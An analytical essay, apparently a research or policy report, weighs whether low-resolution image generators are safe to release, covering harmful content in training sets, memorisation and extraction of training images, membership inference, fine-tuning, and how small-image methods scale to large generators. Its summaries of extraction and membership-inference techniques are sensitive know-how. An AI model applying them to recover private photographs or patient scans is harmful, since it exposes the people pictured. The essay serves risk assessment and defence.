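The cascade formula also shows where the premise is sound. A perfect enlarger would always return a picture that shrinks back to exactly the one it received. Only one small picture could then lead to any given large one, and the integral would reduce to a single product:

p(large) = p(large | small) × p(small)

If the first model in a cascade never generates a particular small image, the cascade never produces the large version. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 cannot draw a named politician, so enlarging its output gives sharper images of the things it can draw, such as trucks and frogs. Chen and colleagues make the related point that mistakes in the coarse structure of their own model's images constrain all the detail that follows.

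Real enlargers depart from this ideal, partly because of the noise that makes them tolerant of errors. As the user adds more noise to the small picture, less of it survives and the enlarger generates more of the result. With enough noise and its own text prompt, an enlarger could replace the truck with something else entirely. It would then be acting as a text-conditioned generator, and the user would not need the CIFAR-10 model.

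## What the training set contains and what the model can be asked to draw

A CIFAR-10 generator would still draw only animals and vehicles even if its pictures were a thousand pixels wide, so some of the safety that people credit to its low resolution comes from its subject matter. The third premise of the low-resolution argument is that the training set contains nothing that could hurt anyone and that users cannot ask the model for anything dangerous. Models of the same resolution differ greatly in whether this is true.

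### People in CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FFHQ

CIFAR-10 has no class for people, but CIFAR-100 has five: "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman", with 600 images each. Krizhevsky offers both datasets on the same page. They have the same number of 32×32 photographs from the same source, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. A class-conditional model trained on CIFAR-100 will draw a child on request, at the same resolution as a CIFAR-10 model.

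Only three of ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes are kinds of people: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver (*Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019). Many photographs in the other classes also contain people. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues ran an automatic face detector over the whole set and paid workers to correct its results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the 1,431,093 images, or 17%. The total is higher than the 1,281,167 training images because it includes images reserved for testing. Faces appear in 59% of the clothing pictures and 48% of the musical instrument pictures, but in fewer than 2% of the bird pictures. In 106 classes, more than half the images contain a face.

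Someone who asks an ImageNet model for a musical instrument will often get a musician too. At 64×64 pixels the musician is usually hard to identify, though a close-up would show more detail. When a person's whole body fills the height of the picture, the head is about eight pixels high, with roughly two pixels between the eyes. That is less detail than in the blurriest celebrity faces that Yip and Sinha tested.

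Every picture in FFHQ shows a face, cropped so that it fills much of the frame. Anyone who trains on FFHQ at 64×64 has chosen to shrink the images and could train on the larger originals instead.

### Three models with 64×64 output

*Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* notes that the models Karras and colleagues posted include one for ImageNet and one for FFHQ, both of which generate 64×64 images. The first stage of DeepFloyd IF, an open-weight cascade, has the same output size, 12,288 numbers per image, but it generates images from free text.

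| Model | What the user supplies | What comes back | Can the user pick a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | One of 1,000 categories | An example of it, sometimes with bystanders | No |
| FFHQ faces | Random numbers | A portrait of an invented person | Not directly |
| Free text | A written description | A picture of what it describes | Yes, if the model has learned that person's appearance |

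The ImageNet model is of very little use to someone who wants to deceive or humiliate anybody. The face model could supply small profile pictures for any number of fake accounts. With the text-to-image model, a user can name a victim and describe a humiliating scene, yet a release rule based on resolution would treat it the same as the other two.

Little of this difference comes from the method. Huang and colleagues used the same basic design for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FFHQ, and the training pictures determined whether a model drew trucks or faces.

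Publishing the weights also loosens the restrictions in the table's second column. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who has the whole model controls its randomness and can make it denoise any picture they like. PULSE steers StyleGAN in another way, by searching through its faces, which is why the table says "not directly" for the face model. But steering can only produce pictures that the model is able to draw, so what the model learned limits its output more firmly than the form of request it accepts.

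### Harmful material in small-image datasets

CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, a collection that included harmful material. Torralba and colleagues built it at MIT from about 79 million pictures, each 32×32 pixels. They took tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and automatically downloaded pictures for each one. Because WordNet includes slurs, the collection did too. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reports categories named after racist and misogynistic insults, with photographs of real people filed under them. The makers of Tiny Images estimated that 23% of the pictures contained people, and Prabhu and Birhane counted none whose subjects had consented.

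MIT withdrew the collection in the summer of 2020, after reporters asked about the audit, and told researchers to delete their copies. Low resolution had not made its contents harmless, and it made the dataset harder to clean. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the dataset's makers explained that people can find 32×32 pictures hard to recognise, so even checking every picture by hand would not guarantee that all the offensive ones were removed. People in the same group's experiments had sorted more than 80% of 32×32 scenes correctly, but a checker with that accuracy would still misjudge millions of pictures in a collection this large.

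CIFAR-10 avoided most of this because its makers relabelled their images and chose ten innocuous classes. ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet. *Towards Fairer Datasets* concluded that at most 158 of the 2,832 categories of people in the full collection should remain, and ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 of these 2,832 categories. The change did not affect the 1,000 classes on which researchers usually train generators, but ImageNet made a version of those with blurred faces. Yang and colleagues found that blurring lowered the accuracy of object-recognition programs by less than one percentage point, but they did not test image generators.

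Prabhu and Birhane found a more serious problem in the 1,000-class set, which contains photographs taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach pictures, many of them in classes such as "bikini" and "brassiere". They could easily identify women in the pictures, including teachers and other professionals, with reverse image search engines. The reduced versions of ImageNet that Chrabaszcz and colleagues published keep every image, so these pictures are in the 64×64 set too, though shrinking them makes the women harder to trace. Most of the harm came from taking and collecting the photographs, and a generator adds to it mainly if it reproduces one of them.

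### Why a generator copies training images

Memorisation is a model's reproduction of individual training images almost exactly, and the way diffusion models are trained actually favours it. Suppose that x is a noisy picture, σ is the amount of noise and x₁, x₂ and so on are the training images. The estimate of the clean picture with the smallest possible training error is a weighted average of the training images:

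D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would generate nothing new. At each step, it would predict a weighted average of its training images. With a lot of noise, many images get a similar weight and the average is a blur. As the noise falls, the nearest training image takes almost all the weight, so the process ends at a copy of it. Real models generate new pictures largely because their developers stop training long before the models learn the task perfectly.

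Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long diffusion models train before they start copying their training images. They used between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 32×32 and converted to greyscale, which leaves 1,024 numbers per face. The models drew good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. The number of steps before copying began grew with the size of the set, at roughly 300 steps per image, so a model trained on 1,000 faces would start to copy at about 300,000 steps. Networks with more weights started copying sooner.

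The risk of memorisation is greatest for a laboratory with few images, and low resolution does not reduce that risk and may increase it. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Yoon and colleagues in which models were more likely to memorise lower-resolution data. A plausible explanation is that a network needs less capacity to store a small picture.

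### The extraction experiments on CIFAR-10

Nasr and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini of Google, tested whether this happens in well-made models trained on a full-sized dataset. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and generated 65,536 pictures from each, just over a million in total. Then they compared every generated picture with every training image.

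Deciding what counts as a copy was harder than it sounds. The obvious test is the average difference between two pictures' pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team accepted anything below 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble one another anyway. They switched to a relative measure, which asks whether a generated picture g is unusually close to one training image x:

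score = distance(g, x) / (½ × average distance from g to its 50 nearest training images)

A score of 1 means that the training image x is half as far from the generated image g as g's neighbours in the training set are on average. One generated picture with a lot of sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it did not count as a copy because many other training images were about as close. Another picture was 0.07 from its nearest match and did count as a copy, because almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away.

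By this test the team found 1,280 different training images among the million generated pictures, or about one for every 820 pictures. These made up 2.5% of the dataset. They also attacked Stable Diffusion, using the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates, and found 109 copies among 175 million generated pictures at 512×512. The two searches used different tests and very different training sets, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of resolution, but the first search shows that 32×32 models can memorise training images.

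The CIFAR-10 figure overstates how many training images an outsider could extract from one released model. The researchers used sixteen models trained on different halves of the data, which together expose more images than a single model would, and they needed the training set to recognise the copies. They describe this as a check that small models can memorise, rather than as an attack. They also found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, and that better diffusion models leaked more.

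### What experiments in 2026 add

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, removed the need to search the training set. They took one public CIFAR-10 model, added a moderate amount of noise to a picture, let the model remove it, and repeated this for 10,000 cycles. Most pictures keep changing, but some memorised ones hardly change at all, so a picture that barely changes over hundreds of cycles is probably a copy. One run settled on a car, then on its mirror image, and the car matched an image on Nasr and colleagues' list. The CIFAR-10 runs all started from training images, which makes the test slightly easier than the one an outsider would face, although the same copies turned up from very different starting points. The paper doesn't report the total number of copies found, so the method's yield can't yet be compared with that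 of the earlier one.

Common training practices also encourage copying. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports between 426 and 530 copied pairs in each batch of 100,000 pictures from four CIFAR-10 models, and recommends removing duplicate images before training. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) describes a different kind of generator, trained for about 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10, which is common for diffusion models. The long training gave it an excellent FID of 0.94, but it also began to produce near-copies of a particular bird.

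Marion and Wu trained models on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and found that FID scores hardly differed whether they compared the output with the training images or with images the model had never seen, even as the model went from producing new pictures to copying. A laboratory therefore has to check for copies separately, and if the dataset is small, it should check unusual images most carefully. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) links copying to how isolated an image is from others in the set, an effect that weakens as the set grows. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) found the same dependence on size in a model that fills in hidden parts of a picture. When trained on a small enough part of CIFAR-10, the model could restore a training image with 95% of it masked.

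### When a copied image matters

Reproducing a truck image from CIFAR-10 harms nobody, because anyone can download the original. The same rate of copying would be serious if the training images were private.

Medical scans are the clearest case. Hospitals hold relatively few of them, which makes memorisation more likely, and some researchers have proposed sharing generated scans to protect patients. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) found that models trained on CT, MR and X-ray images could produce copies of patients' scans. Scardace and colleagues describe a larger study by the same group, in which models memorised more than 37% of patient records and nearly 70% of the generated scans were copies. They also cite work that matched brain scans to individual patients with 100% accuracy. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via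 Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) notes that using more training images and altering them slightly during training reduces copying.

Removing patients' names does not solve the problem either. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) found that, in text-conditioned generators of chest X-rays, the marks left where personal details were removed from the accompanying reports contributed more to memorisation than any other part of the text.

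Low resolution may give brain scans some protection. A scan identifies a person through details such as the folds of the cortex, and shrinking it to 64×64 would lose many of them. Scardace and colleagues also report that people found copies harder to recognise when the generator's quality was poor. This doesn't establish how small a scan must be before it stops identifying anyone, and laboratories do train on small scans, as the ETH Zürich team did at 32×32. The limit is clearer for faces, which friends and colleagues can recognise with only a few pixels between the eyes. A 64×64 generator trained on a few hundred private photographs could therefore expose someone by copying their portrait.

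A model can also compromise privacy without producing a copy of a training picture. In membership inference, someone who already has a picture uses the model to work out whether it was in the training set. Models usually remove noise more accurately from pictures they trained on, so Nasr and colleagues compared a model's error on each picture with the errors of other models trained with and without it. They correctly identified more than 70% of CIFAR-10's training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If everyone in a training set had a particular disease, finding that someone's picture was in it would reveal their diagnosis. The method works whether or not a person could recognise the picture, because a computer makes the comparison.

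Differential privacy offers a formal defence against both risks. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by a single image and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are small, adding or removing one person's image barely changes which model training produces. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) achieved this by capping each image's influence on every training step and adding noise to the result. The protection is built into the weights, so users cannot switch it off as they could an output filter. However, it lowers image quality. With ε = 1, the paper's model of handwritten digits had an FID of 23.4, much better than the previous best of 56.2 but poor for such simple pictures. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues still judged that existing privacy techniques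 reduced quality too much. A laboratory with sensitive data may have to choose between releasing a weak model and releasing none.

### Small models as a starting point for fine-tuning

The third premise could also fail later, if someone fine-tunes a harmless model on harmful pictures. The weights of a CIFAR-10 generator contain general information about edges, colours and shapes, some of which carries over to new subjects. Yang and colleagues found that object-recognition networks trained on ImageNet adapted well to classifying faces, even when every face in the training images had been blurred. Those networks classify pictures rather than draw them, but the result suggests that a model trained without pictures of people could still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning on them.

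Downloading a small model saves a user at most the time needed to train it, which is about three days on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and a week for 64×64 faces. The user still has to collect new pictures to fine-tune it, and the fine-tuned model still generates images at its original size and accepts no text unless someone rebuilds it.

A model fine-tuned on a small number of pictures also tends to reproduce them. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) reports training a finished CIFAR-10 model for another 50,000 steps. Every sample displayed was a near-copy when the training set had 100 images, and none was when it had 20,000. A model of celebrity faces at 256×256 also produced many copies after training on 100 images. Shorter training would probably have produced fewer copies, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a hundred photographs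 of a victim could easily end up with one that just reproduces those photographs.

Large open-weight models are much better suited to this. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw Sprigatito wearing glasses, the model could already draw glasses and follow a written request. A CIFAR-10 model can do neither. Training a LoRA add-on also takes far less compute than full fine-tuning, and the resulting images are several hundred pixels wide from the start. Someone who wants deepfakes of a particular person therefore has little reason to begin with a small class-conditional model. None of these experiments compared a small and a large model on the same new pictures, which would be the most direct test. The argument is also weaker for a 64×64 face model, because what it has learned about faces is more relevant, and weaker still for a 64×64 model that accepts text.

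Fine-tuned models can also expose the people in the pictures used for fine-tuning. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a way to recover training images from personalised models shared online. Some defences against copying change how the model generates pictures, and these fail when an attacker has the full weights. A person who fine-tunes any generator on private photographs and posts the model may therefore be publishing the photographs as well.

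## Methods tested on small images and used in large generators

A laboratory can keep its weights private and still publish the method that produced them. Researchers often test a method on small images because they hope it will later work on large ones. This is a reason to doubt the fourth premise of the low-resolution argument, that a technique tested on small images will not make larger generators more dangerous. Rectified flow, a 2022 method for training image generators, shows how widely such a technique can spread and how much it has to change as it does.

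### Straight paths from noise to image

A picture with 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a diffusion model moves from a point of pure noise to a finished picture along a curved path. Many small steps follow the curve accurately, while a few large ones miss it. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, trained a network to follow straight lines instead. Their program picks a random noise picture x₀, a photograph x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two pictures:

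xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network v receives only xₜ and t, and estimates the direction from the noise to the photograph, x₁ − x₀. Training minimises the squared error, ‖(x₁ − x₀) − v(xₜ, t)‖². To draw a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise z(0) and takes N equal steps:

z(t + 1/N) = z(t) + v(z(t), t)/N

With N = 4, the program moves a quarter of the way in the direction the network gives, recalculates the direction, and repeats this three more times. If the path were straight, one step would be enough.

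The first model's paths still bend, because many lines between noise and photographs cross, and at each crossing the network learns their average direction. The problem is worst at the start of a path, because pure noise contains no clue about which photograph it was paired with. The best estimate there points towards the average of all the training images, so a single step produces a blur. On CIFAR-10, the first model had an FID of 2.58 with 127 passes through the network and 378 with one.

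Liu and colleagues straightened the paths with a procedure they call reflow. They used the first model to turn many noise pictures into finished ones, then trained a second model on those pairs, so that each noise picture had one fixed result. The one-pass FID fell to 12.21 with the second model and 8.15 with a third. But errors built up from one model to the next, so the FID with the full number of passes worsened to 3.36 for the second model and 3.96 for the third. A final round of training for one-pass use lowered the second model's one-pass FID to 4.85.

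These scores came from CIFAR-10, but the paper also included images of bedrooms, churches and faces at 256×256, and of human faces turned into animal faces at 512×512. Its abstract described a training procedure that could be "easily scaled to large models".

### From CIFAR-10 to Stable Diffusion 3

Two of the three authors helped apply the idea to text-to-image generation in 2023, in a system called InstaFlow. Stability AI ran a larger test, reported in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). Esser, Kulal and colleagues noted that researchers had so far shown the method's advantages only in small and medium-sized experiments, mostly with class-conditional models. They compared 61 training formulas on ImageNet and on a collection of captioned pictures, and ranked them under 24 combinations of settings.

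Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, worse than the 2.88 of an older diffusion formula. The team improved it by training more often on values of t near the middle of the path. These are harder to learn, because near either end the best estimate is little more than an average. To choose each t, the team drew a number u from a normal distribution and set t = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This version had the best average rank of all, 1.54.

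Higher resolution required another change. A given amount of noise hides less of a large picture, because more pixels carry information about each part of the scene. For pictures with n and m pixels, the team derived the noise levels that hide about the same amount:

tₘ = s·tₙ / (1 + (s − 1)·tₙ), where s = √(m/n)

In this formula, t = 1 means pure noise, the reverse of the convention above. The derivation assumes a picture of a single colour, so the team also asked people which values of s gave better results. They chose s = 3 for 1024×1024 pictures, which changes a noise level of 0.5 to 0.75.

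Stable Diffusion 3 combined all this with a new network design, better captions and up to 8 billion weights. The team trained it first at 256×256, then at higher resolutions. Black Forest Labs also adopted the method for its Flux family of generators, which *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes, along with Stable Diffusion 3, as rectified flow models. One Flux model, FLUX.1-dev, was among the base models for the child-abuse add-ons that Suriyakumar and colleagues studied. Researchers are still refining reflow. In *Beyond Trajectory Matching*, Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested their version directly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, Stability AI's 1024×1024 text-to-image model.

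The fourth premise is therefore false as a general rule, but this history does not show that rectified flow made the abuse possible. In the comparison by Esser and colleagues, the improved version of rectified flow had an FID (lower is better) of 45.78 on ImageNet with 25 steps, compared with 48.42 for the older diffusion formula. On the captioned pictures, the scores were 89.91 and 90.34. Stability AI could probably have built a similar generator without rectified flow, though it would have needed more steps per picture. Other ingredients also mattered. Replacing half of the training captions with machine-written ones, for example, raised the score on a prompt-following test from 43% to 50%.

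Rectified flow helped most clearly when sampling used few steps, and this advantage grew with model size. Cutting the steps from 50 to 5 lowered a prompt-agreement score by 4.3% in a smaller model and 2.7% in the largest. An experiment on a small model would have understated the method's benefit.

### Distillation at 64 and 1024 pixels

Distillation trains a student model to generate, in one or a few steps, the images that a teacher model takes many steps to produce. The most direct method is to run the teacher many times, save each starting noise image with the finished image, and train the student to turn the noise directly into the finished image.

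Distilling a generator using pairs of noise and the images it makes from that noise works well for the small images of CIFAR-10, but it can be impractical for large generators because the pairs take so long to produce. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* that SDXL takes about five seconds to produce one pair. Producing pairs for the 12 million prompts used in earlier work would take an A100, a data-centre graphics card, about 700 days.

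The new method avoids the pairs by comparing the two models' pictures as groups. Given a noisy version of a student's picture, the teacher estimates how to make it more like a real one. Another diffusion model, trained continuously on the student's output, estimates how to make it more typical of the student. Training moves the student in the direction of the difference between the two estimates. Yin and colleagues also added a discriminator, as in a GAN, that compares the student's pictures with real photographs, which lets the student correct some of its teacher's errors.

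Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Feature Drifting*, simplified the process further in May 2026. They dispensed with both the extra diffusion model and the discriminator. They pass real pictures and the student's pictures through the teacher and record the activity in several of its layers. For each student picture x, the program then calculates a direction of change:

V(x) = V⁺(x) − V⁻(x)

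V⁺ points towards similar real pictures, and V⁻ points towards similar pictures generated by the student. Both give the nearest pictures the most weight. Subtracting V⁻ pushes the student away from generating the same thing repeatedly. The two terms cancel when the two groups of pictures match.

Both papers report results for ImageNet at 64×64 and for SDXL at 1024×1024. Their 64×64 teacher is the ImageNet model that Karras and colleagues posted.

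| Model | Passes at 64×64 | FID at 64×64 | Passes with SDXL | FID with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, best score | 511 | 1.36 | 100 | 19.36 |
| Student of Yin and colleagues | 1 | 1.28 | 4 | 19.32 |
| Student of Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 18.39 |

The FIDs in the two halves of the table were computed against different reference pictures, so scores in one half cannot be compared with scores in the other. Yin and colleagues also shrank the SDXL pictures to 512×512 before scoring them, so the score misses some fine detail. A one-pass version of their SDXL student had an FID of 19.01, slightly better than the four-pass version's, but did worse on a separate measure of detail.

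Zhang and colleagues used experiments on small images to help design those on large ones. At 64×64, they found that adding a little noise to pictures before passing them through the teacher gave better results, and they used the same noise level, 0.1, for SDXL. They also kept the settings of an extra term that encourages variety. Their choice of layers did not carry over, so they had to test it again. After 3,000 training updates on SDXL, four choices of layers produced FIDs between 37 and 156.

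Yin and colleagues had to extend their method to several steps because SDXL was too complex to distil well into one. Their best 64×64 student took about five days to train, and the standard version took two days on seven A100 cards. The SDXL students each took about 60 hours on 64 cards. A team can therefore settle much of a design on small images, using less compute, before training the large model.

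### What cheaper images change

Distillation makes all images faster to generate, including harmful ones. Yin and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 2.59 seconds to generate a 512×512 picture and that their distilled version takes 0.09 seconds. At those speeds, one graphics card could produce 40,000 pictures an hour instead of about 1,400.

Saving two and a half seconds per picture does little for someone who wants one humiliating picture of a classmate, but it helps more if the person wants thousands of pictures or has only a slow computer. Yin and colleagues name fake profiles and misinformation as possible misuses, and both can require many pictures.

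Faster generation also weakens safeguards that work by making most attempts fail. In one test by Creţu and colleagues, 12 attempts were nearly always enough to defeat a training-data filter. If each attempt were equally likely to succeed, those 12 would take about 31 seconds with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about one second with the distilled version.

The subjects a student model can draw still depend mainly on its teacher. For the SDXL student, Yin and colleagues removed unsafe pictures from the 500,000 photographs they gave the discriminator. But the student started with SDXL's abilities and learned from its estimates, so this filter alone would not stop it from drawing harmful subjects that SDXL could already draw.

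Distillation also helps people who build detectors, because they need large numbers of generated images for training. Generating a million images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take one graphics card about 30 days with the original model and 25 hours with the distilled one. The distilled model's images may carry different traces, so they would not fully replace images from the original.

### Whether authors are responsible for later uses

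One argument for not holding researchers responsible for misuse is that other people make many decisions between a paper and any harm. They choose the training pictures, add text prompts, pay for a large model, release it and misuse it. NeurIPS takes a similar view and does not expect papers on generic optimisation algorithms to discuss deepfakes. Another argument is that the idea may reach the public whatever one team does. Esser and colleagues cite three separate papers for the straight-path method, all from 2022 or early 2023, so withholding any one of them would hardly have delayed Stable Diffusion 3.

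Supporters of open publication add that it helps defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how researchers argued this in 2019, after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a fake news generator, to help people study the threat and build protections. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to expose and guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, later an author of the R3GAN paper, replicated GPT-2 with a fellow student to show that a malicious person could do the same.

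Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments come from computer security and depend on conditions that are often missing elsewhere. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, its maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. No such fix exists for a phone call in which a criminal imitates a chief executive's voice, because people reasonably rely on voices to recognise one another. People trust convincing pictures out of a similar habit.

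Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers benefit more if they can apply the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. Defenders benefit more if the knowledge is new to them and there is an effective defence that people can easily adopt. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a new idea mainly helps experts, while publishing code and weights helps people with less skill or money.

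Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it. They do not weigh the wider benefits of open science, but they accept that these could still justify publication.

Judged alone, the rectified flow paper looks fairly safe under this framework, because few people who make abusive pictures could have turned a paper and a CIFAR-10 experiment into a text-to-image model. But Stability AI could, and ordinary users got the method through finished models that companies released. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging research by the family of methods likely to follow it. Their examples include image-generation research that people later used to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. They also recall that critics dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its output was hard to steer,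 a weakness that later work soon began to remove. Later work can also remove low resolution when it is a limit of the experiment rather than the method.

They also reject the excuse that someone else would publish anyway, and say authors should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Defenders of openness can reply that this question also applies to withholding methods. If every laboratory withheld better ways to train generators, medical researchers, artists and people who build detectors would lose them too. The question is also of little help to a team that cannot control what its competitors publish, since the team would lose a publication by holding back and might protect nobody. These are good reasons to publish most such papers, but weaker reasons for saying nothing in them about where the work may lead.

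Whether a use was foreseeable matters more here than how many steps separate it from the research. Liu and colleagues presented easy scaling as a merit of their method, and Yin and colleagues used SDXL to demonstrate theirs. Researchers who present large-scale use as a strength can hardly omit it from their discussion of risks because it is too remote. Mentioning it does not make them responsible for every later decision, and the company that trains and releases the large model has far more control over what people can do with it.

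The company that scales up a method may not discuss the risk either. Esser and colleagues took substantial precautions, filtering sexual content and near-duplicate images out of their training data. Yet they write that their high-resolution text-to-image model has many potential social consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". If a method's inventors leave the risk for those who scale it up to discuss, and they omit it too, none of their papers covers it.

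The NeurIPS question on safeguards covers only the data and models that authors release, so it does not close this gap. A team that releases only a CIFAR-10 generator can truthfully answer that the model poses no high risk, even if the team's method will soon make large generators thirty times faster. Only the broader-impacts question gives the team a place to disclose that effect.

### Safeguards for a method

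Most of the usual safeguards don't apply when only a method is released, because there are no images to filter or watermark and no training set to clean. The licence on a model used to develop the method doesn't restrict its use with other models either. Yin and colleagues used an ImageNet teacher whose licence barred commercial use and an SDXL teacher under a different licence, but someone else can apply the published method to a third teacher with its own terms.

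Authors can still limit what they release. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as separate choices, so a team could publish the idea and delay the code, or share some tools only with other researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that even a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the idea easier to apply. Withholding the code for rectified flow would have achieved especially little, because its training rule and update rule each fit on one line. A delay might matter more for a distillation method with several interacting networks, which is harder to reproduce.

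A team can also prepare defences while developing the method. For a faster generator, it could test whether existing detectors recognise the new images and whether the teacher model's watermark survives distillation, then publish the results. Releasing a new detector to everyone is riskier. Grover's developers found that their detector was worse at catching articles that had already passed it, unless it was trained on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. That reasoning would favour giving it to platforms and newsrooms first.

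The owner of a teacher model can also limit distillation by keeping the weights on a server and returning only finished pictures. Both methods described above run the teacher's network during training and use its noise estimates or internal activity, which the pictures don't provide. Outsiders could still train a model on the pictures, but they could not apply either method as published.

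## What a small model adds to the tools already available

The fifth premise of the low-resolution argument is that releasing a new generator adds nothing to what people can already do with the large number of existing image tools, many of them free. Huang and colleagues relied on this premise when they explained why R3GAN had no safeguards. Testing it means comparing the world with and without the release, and finding out which tools people misuse in practice.

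### How to measure what a release adds

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected amounts of harm:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

Suppose people make 1,000 abusive pictures with a new model, and would have made 950 of them with another program if the model had never come out. The release is responsible for the other 50. People can therefore misuse a model heavily even though its release made little difference. The number of pictures they would have made anyway is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release.

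Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of general-purpose models with public weights:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those existing tools and defences.
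5. Judge how easily people could build new defences or improve the old ones.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to sexual images of people who had not consented to them. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping and other early machine-learning programs. Users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models still added considerable risk, because someone could fine-tune one on a particular person and pass the result to people with no expertise. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop, but that a crackdown on models tailored to this abuse was feasible and warranted.

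The same steps gave a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, at least with the models of early 2024. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the new models too. A model's marginal risk therefore depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

A laboratory can compare posting the weights with the current situation, or with offering the model through a website it controls, as long as it does not assume that the website's filters work. The framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so a small marginal risk does not by itself settle whether to publish.

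The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a government draft of voluntary guidelines, also covers only the risk that a model adds. It notes that people with bad intentions may already have tools that suit them better. The guidelines concern very large models, but according to a footnote, people can also misuse many smaller, specialised ones.

### R3GAN's reason and its training costs

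Huang and colleagues gave two reasons: larger models produce better pictures, and training a model like theirs is affordable. In terms of the six steps, they described the existing tools but did not connect them to a particular threat. Elsewhere in the paper they mentioned two threats, personalised deepfakes and fake influencers.

Huang and colleagues had a stronger answer on personalised deepfakes than the one they gave. In their discussion of limitations, they say that R3GAN is unsuitable for editing images or for controlled generation. They started from StyleGAN but left out the features that help a user find an existing photograph's counterpart inside the model or change one aspect of a face at a time. This lack of control also makes it hard to keep a face the same from one picture to the next, which a fake influencer requires. For a single invented portrait, StyleGAN already offered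 1024×1024 pixels, compared with R3GAN's 256×256.

Training the CIFAR-10 model took four days on eight NVIDIA L40 graphics cards, or 768 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one card running for an hour). That would cost about $1,400 at $1.80 an hour, the February 2024 rental price that Kapoor and colleagues quote for a different card, the A100. A face model took roughly three weeks on eight A6000 cards, or about 4,000 GPU-hours.

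The compute figures for ImageNet are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report one day on 32 H100 cards and put this at about 5,000 GPU-hours, but 32 cards running for 24 hours supply only 768. Their settings list 32 cards for the 32×32 model and 64 for the 64×64 model, and even 64 cards would need more than three days to reach 5,000 GPU-hours. The compute used could therefore be several times higher than "one day on 32 H100s" suggests, although even 5,000 GPU-hours would cost only about $9,000 at the A100 price and rather more on H100s.

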